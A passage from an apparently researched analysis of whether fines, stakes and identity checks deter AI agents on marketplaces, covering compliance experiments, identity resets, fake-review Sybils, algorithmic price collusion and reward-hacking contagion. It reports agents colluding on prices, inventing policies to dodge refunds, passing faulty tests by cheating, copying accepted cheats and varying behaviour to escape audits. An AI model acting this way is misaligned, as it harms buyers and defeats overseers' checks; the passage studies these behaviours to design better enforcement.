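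The size of the fines explains part of the rest. In the toner experiment, the small fine was a fifth of the gain, and compliance fell. The large fine was 2.4 times the gain, and almost every agent under the command complied. The market fines also exceeded the gain each time the controller imposed them. But long periods often passed between them, and one firm's fines averaged only a third of what it could gain by dividing the market. If agents responded only to the money they lost, such infrequent fines should have had little effect.

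The notices probably account for part of the effect. In a follow-up to the toner experiment, the employee replied to agents that had chosen an uncertified vendor under the small fine. When the employee only asked them to double-check, between 0 and 62 percent of answers changed to a certified vendor, depending on the model, compared with 67 to 100 percent when the employee said that the regulation required a certified vendor. The fine was the same in both cases. A firm in the market received a similar correction every round, with advice on how to return to good standing.

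It is less clear how much it matters that the market fines were real deductions. Garra's pricing agents charged less when penalties reduced their profits, even without being told about the penalties, so some agents can learn from a deduction alone. The Qwen agents did not, but their punishment often had little connection with free riding, whereas the penalty in Garra's market grew as a firm kept its prices high. The prompts that Teo reproduces also list past contributions and earnings without explaining why an agent lost tokens. A deduction is more likely to change an agent's conduct if it reliably follows the violation and the agent can see the connection.

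Different goals and models could also explain some of the conflict between the two experiments. The market agents were told to maximize long-run profit, which is a stronger reason to break a rule than a tight budget for toner. Both experiments tested models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, but they had no model in common.

The results suggest that a platform should first make its rule easy for an agent to check, then tell the agent promptly when it has broken the rule. Fines can also help if they are large enough. A weak fine can work less well than no fine when the rule is a clear command, but it can help when agents would otherwise treat the rule as optional.

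### Penalties that act through the deployer

Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amounts of fines out of the prompts of models such as Gemini 3 Flash. A platform that publishes its scale of sanctions cannot stop agents from reading it, but it can give agents the rule as a command and send the amounts to their deployers.

This helps only if the deployer wants its agent to comply. A company that would rather save $2,400 can choose a model that breaks weakly enforced rules, or have a manager authorize any vendor. The fine then has to deter the company. Suppose auditors catch one violation in five and the fine is $15,000. Each violation saves the company $2,400 but costs it an average of $3,000 in fines, for a net loss of $600. If its agent places 100 orders a year and breaks the rule in half of them, the company loses $30,000 a year. It would do better to switch to a more compliant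 model, even if the fine had no effect on how either model behaved.

With a fine of $7,200, the expected cost of a violation would be only $1,440, and the company would make more money by keeping the less compliant agent. A fine on the deployer therefore still has to satisfy the deterrence condition. But the deployer can respond to the fine once, when it chooses and instructs its agent, so regulators do not need the agent to weigh costs correctly in every transaction.

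### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of the experiments compared here tested the strongest models of late 2026. The toner experiment used mostly open models that a company might adapt for its own use, along with fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran theirs in early 2025, and Qwen 2.5 is older still. Newer models could be better at comparing a fine with a gain, which would make adequate fines more effective and weak ones more dangerous. They could also be more likely to follow rules whatever the fine. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty found in 2026 that two recent Claude models never cheated on coding tasks while the other five models tested did, but the study did not compare different fines.

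A better experiment would have current models make a long series of purchases from a budget that carries over from one to the next. Researchers would vary, one at a time, the chance of an audit, the amount of the fine, whether the agent reads about the fine or only loses the money, and whether it receives a notice after a violation. They would also compare a vague rule with one that an agent can easily check.

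It would be especially useful to start with a prompt stating that the rule carries no penalty at all. The agent would then have no unknown punishment to fear, so adding a small, certain fine could only make a violation more expensive. The main explanations would predict different results:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agents weigh the fine against the gain | Compliance rises sharply once the expected fine exceeds the saving |
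| A stated fine reveals weak enforcement | Describing audits as unlikely lowers compliance even when no amount is given |
| A fine becomes a price | A small, certain fine lowers compliance with a rule that previously had no penalty |
| Agents follow corrections | Notices raise compliance just as much without a fine |
| Agents learn from losses | Compliance rises over time even when nobody mentions the fine |

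Several of these could be true at once, and the answer could differ between models. Running about 400 trials of each version would measure a compliance rate to within 5 percentage points, whereas the 25 trials in the toner experiment give a margin of almost 20 points.

Halfway through, the researchers should remove the fine for some agents but let them keep their memory of earlier purchases. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several studies of authority and sanctions among language-model agents and found none that examined whether compliance recovers after enforcement ends. If compliance stayed low after a small fine was removed, as punctuality did in Haifa, platforms would need to be much more careful about trying weak penalties on agents that remember them.

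A second group of participants should choose the models, write the prompts and pay the fines with their own money. If their agents complied more under a larger fine, even when the prompts never mentioned the fine, the penalty would have worked by influencing the deployers' choices.

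## Can an agent escape a penalty by taking a new identity?

A fine on a deployer works only if the platform can find the deployer again. Where anyone can open an account, a deployer can abandon the one that broke the rules and return under a new one. This is called an identity reset. Human sellers do this too, but they have to rebuild their business by hand, while an agent can open the new account itself and carry on where the old one stopped.

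### What a ban removes

The battery seller has an account on the marketplace, a running program with its own instructions and memory, and a model that thousands of other deployers may also use. A ban removes only the account. The deployer can copy the instructions and memory to a new account in minutes, and the new agent will behave like the old one. The marketplace could ban every agent that uses the same model, but this would punish deployers who did nothing wrong. A deployer can also keep an account with a good record and replace the model, so an untested agent gets that record.

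*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without authorization. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

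Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a person who can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out an agent with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. A platform that wants to fine deployers needs only thin identity. To deter the agent itself, the platform must identify the right agent, and that agent must still exist when the penalty is applied.

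### Why newcomers pay for other people's resets

The standard result on this problem comes from *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), which models a large population whose members repeatedly meet strangers, can cheat them, and can change their names for free. If everyone trusts newcomers, cheaters lose nothing because they can always return under a new name. Cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues". Friedman and Resnick proved that, when people occasionally make mistakes, no other convention can sustain much more cooperation than this one.

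Honest newcomers suffer because nobody can tell them from cheats returning under new identities. An entry fee would let members trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out people who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also considered free pseudonyms that users can't replace. An intermediary would issue one to each person, using encryption to keep the person's name private.

### Reputation as something to lose and something to steal

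In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli note that a good reputation brings an agent more business, which makes honesty more valuable, but also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money, which it could steal.

In each period, the agent in their model either works honestly or steals what it can and starts again with a poor reputation. Its payoffs for the period are

honest work: fv − aκSv − c

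theft: (θ − κS)v − κR.

The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the volume of business the agent handles, which grows with its average score and with the length of its record;
- f is the fee it earns, as a share of that volume;
- θ is the share of the volume it could steal;
- κS is the stake, also as a share of the volume, which it loses if it steals;
- a is the cost of locking up each dollar of stake for one period;
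- c is the cost of doing good work;
- κR is the cost of starting again.

Setting c aside and looking at one period only, theft stops paying once the stake reaches

κS = [θ − f − κR/v] / (1 − a).

Gatta and colleagues evaluate this at the largest volume an agent can reach, where it could steal the most. With θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, κR = 0.01, v = 1 and a = 0.02, the stake is 0.44/0.98, or about 45 percent of the volume.

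For example, a purchasing agent might handle $100,000 of customers' money a month, earning $5,000 in fees. It could steal $50,000 and spend $1,000 on starting again. With a stake of $44,900, it would end up with about $4,100 whether it stole and lost the stake or worked honestly and paid the stake's $900 monthly cost. The price of a new identity barely affects the stake required here, which would rise only to about $45,900 if a new identity were free. To do without a stake, the platform would have to make starting again cost $45,000.

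The formula leaves out several things that would raise the necessary stake. If good work costs the agent $2,000 a month, the stake must be about $46,900. The model also assumes the agent always loses its stake when it steals. If the platform caught only half of all thefts, the stake would have to exceed 90 percent of the volume.

### How long it takes to start again

The largest omission is the business a thief loses by abandoning its old reputation, which makes theft less profitable. The size of this loss depends on how quickly the thief can build a new reputation.

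In a simplified version of the model, suppose the purchasing agent values a dollar next month at 95 cents today. At that rate, its fees from this month onward are worth $100,000 today. After a theft, it earns nothing for some months and then recovers its full business at once.

| Months without business after a theft | Stake needed to deter theft |
|---|---|
| 0 | $44,900 |
| 3 | $32,900 |
| 6 | $21,400 |
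| 12 | $400 |
| 13 or more | None |

An agent that takes a new identity therefore escapes most of the penalty if it can recover its customers in weeks, but very little of it if recovery takes more than a year. The one-period formula describes the worst case, in which recovery is immediate.

The table also shows the cost of Friedman and Resnick's dues. If customers avoid every new agent for six months, an honest newcomer loses $30,000 in fees. In return, its stake falls from $44,900 to $21,400, which saves about $470 a month in capital costs. Waiting therefore makes sense mainly for newcomers that can't raise the larger stake, since the others would do better to post it and start work immediately.

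An agent's patience matters as much as its recovery time. An agent that values next month's dollar at only 80 cents values its future fees at $25,000, so it would rather steal $50,000 even if it could never return. Gatta and colleagues show that when reputations change slowly, such an agent becomes more tempted to steal as its reputation improves, because the amount it can steal grows faster than the value of its future fees. A platform that relaxes its checks on highly rated agents would then be giving more freedom to the agents with the most to gain from theft.

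### Wiping the record or marking it down

An agent does not always gain by starting over under a new identity. Gatta and colleagues compared an agent that must start over after a theft with one that keeps its account and receives a bad review. If the old record was good, keeping it makes theft more attractive, because part of the reputation survives. Suppose each new review counts for 1 percent of an agent's score. An agent with a score of 0.90 that robs a customer and receives a zero still has a score of 0.891. Averaging a proven theft into a long record barely punishes it, and platforms would do better to cancel the record.

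Their numerical results support the same conclusion. They computed the share of possible reputations at which theft is profitable for an agent that could steal 70 percent of its volume and earned a 6 percent fee. That share was generally smaller when a thief had to start again than when it kept its old account, and it generally shrank as the stake rose or the agent became more patient. In one set of runs with very slow-changing reputations, a stake of 30 percent or less was enough to eliminate theft at every reputation, while the one-period formula gives 61 percent for the same settings.

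### When a larger stake backfires

An honest agent keeps paying to lock up its stake, while a thief loses the stake once. If the agent values a dollar next month at 97 cents today and capital costs 4.5 percent a month, keeping one dollar staked indefinitely costs $1.50 in today's money. For an agent with a lot of business, a larger stake can then make theft more tempting, because each added dollar raises the cost of staying honest by more than it raises the thief's loss.

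This does not necessarily produce more theft. For slow-changing reputations, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger stake never makes theft more profitable than honesty where honesty was more profitable before, as long as the cost of capital stays below the fee rate. The extra temptation falls on large agents, which have the most to gain from staying honest. The proof no longer holds if the stake costs more than the whole fee. For the purchasing agent, that would happen at a capital cost of just over 10 percent a month, which few solvent deployers would pay.

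Large stakes also give an agent less reason to improve its service, because an agent that pays more to hold its stake earns less from each additional customer. In the model, the best stake is therefore the smallest one that prevents theft. Platforms could also pay interest on stakes, which would reduce the cost to honest agents without reducing what thieves lose.

### What a public registry can establish

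ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, gives each agent a lasting public record. One registry issues the agent an identity number, a second collects customers' scores, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work. The first two went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

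An identity number persists, but it doesn't show who is behind the agent. One operator can register as many agents as it likes. On Ethereum, nearly half of the agents were registered in batches of up to 182, and the top 1 percent of wallets held 58.5 percent of all agents. The identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it. Most registrations seem to be placeholders, since only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service.

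The scores are easy to fake. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another wallet and use it to rate them. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers that behaved like Sybils, accounts that one operator runs while posing as many independent people.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
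| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flags are based on patterns of behavior, so the exact shares could be wrong, but the cost of a fake review is not in doubt. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98 percent of reviews include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and that one perfect score is enough to lift the typical rated agent above 90. If customers trusted these scores, a thief could recover its reputation for a few cents. The purchasing agent would then be in the top row of the table, where it takes a stake of about 45 percent to deter theft.

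Platforms could ignore reviews without proof of payment. This would remove the cheapest fakes, but an operator can pay its own agent from another wallet and get the money back, less a small transaction fee. *AgentValve* instead limits how much money fake identities can put at risk. For example, a buyer's agent could be limited to $500 on its first order from any seller without a verified owner, however good the seller's score. The operator of a thousand fake sellers could still collect $500 from each of a thousand buyers, so a limit per buyer works best alongside a stake for each seller.

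### Verifying the deployer

A platform can also verify the person or firm behind each account, as banks do with their customers. A banned deployer then cannot return under its own name. The patient purchasing agent would lose $100,000 in fees if it were permanently excluded, twice what it could steal, so the platform does not need to require a stake from it. The impatient agent would still steal, but its victims could identify the person or firm to sue.

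Deployers can get around identity verification by using someone else's name. If a stranger will open an account for $2,000, verification adds only $2,000 to the cost of starting again. If the new account can immediately trade as much as the old one did, verification reduces the necessary stake by about the same amount. The platform gains much more if it also limits each verified newcomer to small orders at first, because the deployer must then pay for a name and wait before placing large orders.

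Honest deployers may also resist being traced. Arbel and colleagues note that anyone who runs an agent risks liability for it and so has a reason to prefer that it be untraceable. Some businesses would also rather not ask whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents to present a registered credential and businesses to check it. A business that failed to check might share the liability. The credential would not normally reveal the owner's name to the other party, just as a shop can accept a card without learning much about the cardholder.

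### Corporations run by AI agents

The credential would belong to a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Like any company, an A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued. AI agents would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it, and a public register would list them.

An A-corp acts through cryptographic keys. Its owner gives a master key to one agent, the manager, which can issue limited permissions to others. For example, one agent might be allowed to compare suppliers but not pay them, and another to spend up to $100. Before accepting an order, a seller checks the permission against the public register. If the order is valid, it binds the A-corp, which cannot later object that a subordinate agent exceeded its instructions. Every order also leaves a record of which key authorized it.

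If the manager starts seventeen copies of itself, a court doesn't have to decide whether they are one agent or seventeen, because the A-corp pays for whatever they do with its keys. The company also keeps its debts if the model is replaced.

The A-corp proposal deals less well with resets, since an owner could let one A-corp fail and form another. Arbel and colleagues answer a different worry, that agents will form a new A-corp for every copy. They reply that each one would cost money to register and fund, and that splitting up a business makes it harder to run. A reset would also incur the registration and funding costs, but they would discourage it only if they were large compared with what the agent could steal. The public list of owners is a better safeguard, since a platform could refuse any new A-corp that belongs to the owner of a failed one. Arbel and colleagues also promise a reply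 to the worry that criminals will switch identities, but then answer other objections instead.

Limited liability creates another gap. Owners would normally lose only what they had invested, so an A-corp with $10,000 could steal $50,000, pass the stolen money on, and leave only $10,000 for its victims to recover. Courts can hold owners liable if the company had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud, but victims must first find the owners and sue them. A minimum capital requirement would work sooner. It would act as a bond, so the sums for the purchasing agent would apply to it.

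### Does the entity that pays also decide?

The law can fine an A-corp, but the fine deters only if it matters to whichever agent made the decision. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna takes the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did. The law must treat the first pair as two agents and the second as one, but nobody can see inside an AI system well enough to know which case applies.

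They argue that A-corps will solve this problem themselves. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals risks losing all of these resources, so it will share control only with agents whose goals it trusts and watch the rest closely. Some managers will choose badly, and their A-corps will waste money, lose lawsuits and run out of computing power. The A-corps that survive will be those whose agents act together like a single agent with consistent goals. Even if none of its agents cares about the law, such an A-corp would avoid fines because they take resources it needs.

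The incentive argument is stronger for agents with long-term goals. An agent told to earn as much as possible by Friday has no use for money on Monday, so the prospect of bankruptcy next month may not restrain it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owner can also undermine the incentive by withdrawing the A-corp's money as dividends.

Another weakness of selection is that it removes only the company. The model, instructions and memory that led it to cheat can be reused in another A-corp unless the owner changes them. Owners will learn to avoid models that bankrupt them, but some may prefer a model that cheats without getting caught. Companies whose fraud goes undetected can survive selection, and victims bear the losses from each failure along the way.

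Experimental evidence on selection is indirect. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which 25 agents running on five models hired one another for tasks such as data analysis. Buyers had to pay half the agreed price and could withhold the rest after seeing the work. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Agents that paid more of the agreed price tended to end up richer (correlation 0.44), so selection by wealth would have favored reliable payers to some extent.

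When the market selected more strongly, replacing three agents every three rounds (six times the original rate), both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. One possible reason is that agents likely to be removed sooner have less to gain from a good reputation. A 4 percent monthly risk of removal, the average rate per round in that version, would cut the value of the purchasing agent's future fees from $100,000 to about $57,000, barely more than it could steal. Liu and colleagues did not let agents steal or return under new names, and the runs lasted only 24 rounds, so their results give reason to doubt that selection works quickly but do not test A-corps.

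They also tried adding information to each agent's identity by revealing which model it ran on. Agents then traded mostly with others on the same model, and neither quality nor wealth improved as hoped. A platform may do better to keep this information for its own investigations.

### Evidence from live markets

Public registries already hold some of the necessary data. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) combines each agent's identity, changes of ownership and reviews. Researchers could use it to see whether complaints rise after an identity changes owners, or shortly before an agent becomes inactive. But the dataset cannot show that two wallets belong to the same person, which a study of resets needs to know. Refunds and disputed payments would also be a better measure of misconduct than review scores, because so many reviews are fake.

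A marketplace that privately verifies its deployers, but lets them trade under pseudonyms, could observe resets directly. It could count how many banned deployers open another account and measure how long each takes to regain its old volume of business. If most need more than a year, the threat of losing a reputation is probably enough to deter patient deployers. If most need only a few weeks, the marketplace needs large stakes or a ban that covers any new account the deployer opens. It could then introduce stakes in some product categories before others and check whether theft falls most where recovery is fastest, as the model predicts.

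The marketplace could test whether the entity that pays a fine also makes the decisions by tracking agents' behavior after they are fined. If Arbel and colleagues are right, the agents in charge will tighten permissions and prevent a second violation without the owner's help. If violations stop only when a person rewrites the instructions or changes the model, the fine works by influencing the deployer, and legal personality for the agent adds little. If violations continue until the money runs out and then resume under a new company, the fine has deterred neither the agent nor its owner.

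## Do penalties work when harm arises among many adapting agents?

Tracing an agent to its deployer helps only if the platform knows which agent did wrong. Sometimes nobody can tell, because the harm comes from several agents responding to one another and each one's behavior looks innocent on its own. If two sellers' agents settle on a high price without communicating, buyers overpay, but neither agent has lied or made a deal. The platform could write a more precise rule, such as a price limit, but agents can learn the limit and stay just under it. Researchers have studied both problems most closely in pricing.

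### How algorithms learned to keep prices high

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the profit it expects from each action in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, and the action was one of 15 prices. After each round, each agent updated the entry for the price it had just charged. The agents tried random prices often at first, then less and less. They could not communicate, yet their prices settled well above the competitive level.

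In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents. If the product costs $10 to make, the competitive price in this market is $14.73 and a monopolist would charge $19.25. The agents charged about $17.75 on average, and at that price each seller earns about 44 percent more than under competition.

Some evidence from real markets supports this. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised profit margins at German gas stations only in markets with more than one station. If the software had only helped each station set better prices, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. The researchers could not observe how the software learned.

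### A cartel or a habit?

Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to punishment. When they forced one agent to undercut its rival for a round, the rival cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same response, and undercutting was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. With 1,000 potential customers for the $10 product, a seller that undercut its rival would gain an average of $350 in that round and lose $2,080 afterwards. Their other tests suggest that the rival's response was not a deliberate threat. When they stopped the agents from learning further, they found that an agent also cut its price after its rival raised one. Against an opponent that would have kept its price high until undercut, 77 percent of agents undercut it within four rounds and accepted low prices from then on. A seller that planned many rounds ahead could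 also have earned an average of 17.5 percent more by departing from the high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices lasted because the agents had stopped trying alternatives.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* also tested Q-learning agents and concluded that they do punish. The agents answered a price cut with another about 1.3 times as large, and the first cut lost money. The two papers largely agree about how the agents behave but differ on whether a response that makes undercutting unprofitable counts as punishment if almost any change in price would have triggered it.

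A seller that keeps its price high because it fears retaliation might lower it if a fine cost more than a price war, but an agent that has stopped trying lower prices won't discover that a lower price would avoid the fine.

Trading programs can fall into a similar habit. *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a study in which bots in simulated markets collectively avoided trading aggressively. In the trading tests of *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, random price movements made aggressive orders look unprofitable, so the agents abandoned them. Trading more aggressively would have been profitable, and no agent punished a rival that did so.

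Changing which agents compete with each other may work better than a fine. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents that had learned separately, the gap between their prices and the competitive level shrank by 80 percent. But Calvano and colleagues found that agents that keep learning can return to high prices after tens of thousands of rounds. Thirty thousand rounds take about three weeks if sellers change their prices every minute, and about 82 years if they change them once a day.

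### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues (2024) showed that language models also keep prices above the competitive level. The agents wrote plans between rounds, and many of the plans mentioned avoiding a price war. Garra reports that an agent's prices rose when the researchers inserted such a passage into its plan. One version of the prompt led agents to emphasize keeping prices up, while another led them to emphasize undercutting and experimenting.

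Newer tests suggest that few of these agents would carry out the threat. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, only one of nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished a rival for undercutting, and only two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Several set prices by crude rules of thumb that gave different results when the researchers changed only the currency unit.

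Training can produce either kind of agent. The researchers trained a small model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learned to keep its own price high without ever punishing. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, the model learned to match the cuts. Two copies of the first version could earn the same profits together as two copies of the second, but only copies of the second punished each other, and they did so in only four of nine training runs. A platform that sees only prices and profits could not tell which kind of agent it had.

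Agents that can exchange messages sometimes collude openly. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the testing company Andon Labs, had 20 models run simulated vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). The models were told to maximize profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. In some runs, four agents competed and could email one another. Three of them formed a price cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another undercutting it.

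The agents also invented company policies to avoid giving refunds. They paid for the computing power they used to think, so some began dismissing refund requests without reviewing them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later Andon Labs test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

Rules are easier to enforce against open deals, because the emails show who took part. American law was also written for such deals. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) explains that courts require an express agreement before they find a company liable for price-fixing. If platforms punished only written deals, agents might learn to stop writing them and keep charging the same prices.

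Some critics question whether tacit collusion by agents needs a remedy. They point out that people may lawfully do the same, and that the experiments use small, closed markets that encourage it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* considers and rejects both objections. Still, the second is a good reason not to assume that a marketplace with hundreds of sellers would behave like a simulation with two.

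### A penalty inside the learning rule

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, tried to train collusion away. They simulated two competing platforms, each of which used Q-learning to set one price for buyers and another for sellers. Whenever a platform updated its table, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the profit it had just earned:

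penalty = ρ[(p_b − p̄_b)₊ + (p_s − p̄_s)₊].

Here p_b and p_s are the platform's prices for buyers and sellers, and p̄_b and p̄_s are the averages across both platforms. The plus sign means negative differences count as zero, and ρ sets how severe the penalty is. If one platform charges buyers $18 and the other charges $16, the average is $17 and the first platform's penalty is ρ × $1.

The researchers measured collusion on a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means fully collusive profits. In two markets where users benefited strongly from one another's presence, collusion was above 0.7 without the penalty. It fell to about 0.3 when ρ was 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in the other. Larger penalties pushed it toward zero, and very large ones pushed profits below the competitive level. The right value of ρ depends on the market, so a regulator would have to estimate it for each one.

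The formula does not penalize two platforms that charge the same high price. It may have worked in the simulation because the agents found their prices by trial and error, and whichever charged more at each step lost money. Language models that both started at $18 would never trigger the penalty.

The greater obstacle is access to the agent's training code. The penalty changes the numbers an agent learns from, so someone has to build it into the training. A marketplace sees an agent's prices and orders, but the code belongs to the deployer or the developer. A deployer could also expect to earn more by removing the penalty. Chica and colleagues accept that the method works only if regulators enforce it.

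A platform can deduct real money instead. This has much the same effect on an agent that is still learning from its net profits. But if the deployer stopped the agent's learning after training, a fine won't change its prices until someone retrains or replaces it.

### Who caused the harm?

In a human cartel, investigators can trace decisions to particular people. Idowu and colleagues point out that when learning agents collude, it is very hard to establish what in their training produced the collusion. A deployer may then face a penalty for behavior it never programmed.

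Even a record of every price would not show how much harm each agent caused. Suppose ten sellers charge $18 for a battery that would cost $15 under competition, and buyers overpay by $30,000 a week. If one seller had charged $15 and the others had kept their prices, its customers would have saved $3,000. If the others had matched its price, buyers would have saved all $30,000. The seller's share of the blame depends on how its rivals would have reacted, which remains in dispute even in the simulations.

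It can also be unclear whether the agents coordinated at all. Agents that run on the same model may choose the same price because they reason alike, and in a new kind of market there may be no known competitive price to compare it with. Idowu and colleagues add that heavy penalties for coordination could discourage useful cooperation. Two sellers might divide a city to share delivery vans, which saves money for everyone, or to avoid competing, which raises prices, and their sales records could look alike in both cases.

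### Staying just under the limit

A platform can avoid some of these questions by penalizing a measurable outcome, such as a price above a published limit. Suppose batteries would sell for $15 under competition, and each seller's agent has learned that every dollar it adds, up to a price of $20, earns another $100 a week. The platform announces a fine for any price above $18. The agent then charges exactly $18 and gains $300 a week without ever paying the fine, so a larger fine would make no difference.

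The platform could instead draw the limit at random each week, anywhere between $15 and $20, after sellers have set their prices. An agent charging $18 would then have a 60 percent chance of exceeding it. With a fine of $500, each added dollar raises the expected fine by $100, which cancels the gain from charging more. An agent might learn how the draw works, but it would not find a safe price above $15. However, an honest seller whose costs justified a price of $16 would also expect to lose $100 a week in fines.

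A human reviewer could take those costs into account. Suppose the reviewer examines one in ten prices above $15 and recognizes 80 percent of the unjustified ones. The chance of detection is 8 percent, so the fine must be $6,250 to offset the $500 that an agent gains by charging $20. If the reviewer wrongly fines 5 percent of justified prices, the honest seller expects to lose about $31 a week.

| Trigger | Fine needed to keep prices at $15 | Expected weekly loss for an honest seller charging $16 |
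|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of $18 | No fine is enough | $0 |
| Random limit between $15 and $20 | $500 | $100 |
| Human review of one price in ten | $6,250 | About $31 |

Review looks attractive in this example, but it takes staff time, and agents may learn which explanations reviewers accept. A sliding charge of $100 for each dollar above $15 would have the same average effect as the random limit without leaving the outcome to chance, although the honest seller would still pay $100. Every version except the fixed limit requires the platform to know that $15 is the competitive price.

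Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may vary their behavior or take turns breaking a rule to escape detection. They recommend random audits in addition to audits triggered by suspicious patterns. The platform can then keep its rule fixed and public, so that honest sellers know what is allowed, without letting violators predict when it will check.

A bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024 would have banned pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data. Chica and colleagues point out that the bill would not have banned their agents, which learned to collude using only public prices.

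### When punishing one agent teaches the others

Platforms also punish violators to set an example, which could backfire if other agents learn from it how to commit the violation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told them to report an impossible task and not to write code just to pass the test. Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the record held only honest work.

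Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Another experiment tested something closer to an exemplary sanction. It added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalized. Copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent.

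Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Acceptance may serve as permission, and the record shows a method that works. A penalty withdraws the permission but leaves the method visible. This could explain why news of another office's fine worked better in the toner experiment. Those agents already knew which vendor was cheapest, so they learned nothing from the news about how to break the rule.

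A platform that wants a penalty to deter others should therefore announce the rule and the penalty but give the details only to the deployer it is punishing. It should also remove the offending listing quickly, although Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops others from copying it.

The experiment is a weak test of deterrence, because the line about the penalty gave no amount and the agents that read it had no money at stake. Not every model copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks involved programming, so the results may not carry over to sellers that copy one another's false claims.

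Early warnings reduced cheating more than notice of a penalty did. When an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, compared with 82 percent when the cheat had already been accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbors, and had one agent cheat in every round. Without warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but it reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. On a platform where violations spread this fast, other agents may copy the first violator long before it is fined a week later.

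### Charging the whole group

Defenders of penalties can reply that a platform doesn't need to find a culprit. It could charge every seller in a product category when the average price is too high, and leave the sellers to work out how to lower it.

The charge has to be large because each seller has little influence on the average. If ten battery sellers each gain $100 a week for every dollar their price exceeds $15, a seller that cuts its price by $1 gives up $100 but lowers the average by only 10 cents. To make the cut worthwhile, each seller must pay at least $1,000 a week for every dollar by which the average exceeds $15. In general, the charge per seller must be at least the individual gain multiplied by the number of sellers.

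If every agent responds, prices fall to $15 and nobody pays. But if one agent ignores the charge and stays at $18, the average price is $15.30 and every seller owes $300 a week. The nine innocent sellers pay $2,700 in total, while the one at fault loses only what it gained. With a hundred sellers, one such agent would cost the other 99 a total of $29,700. Honest sellers might leave the platform.

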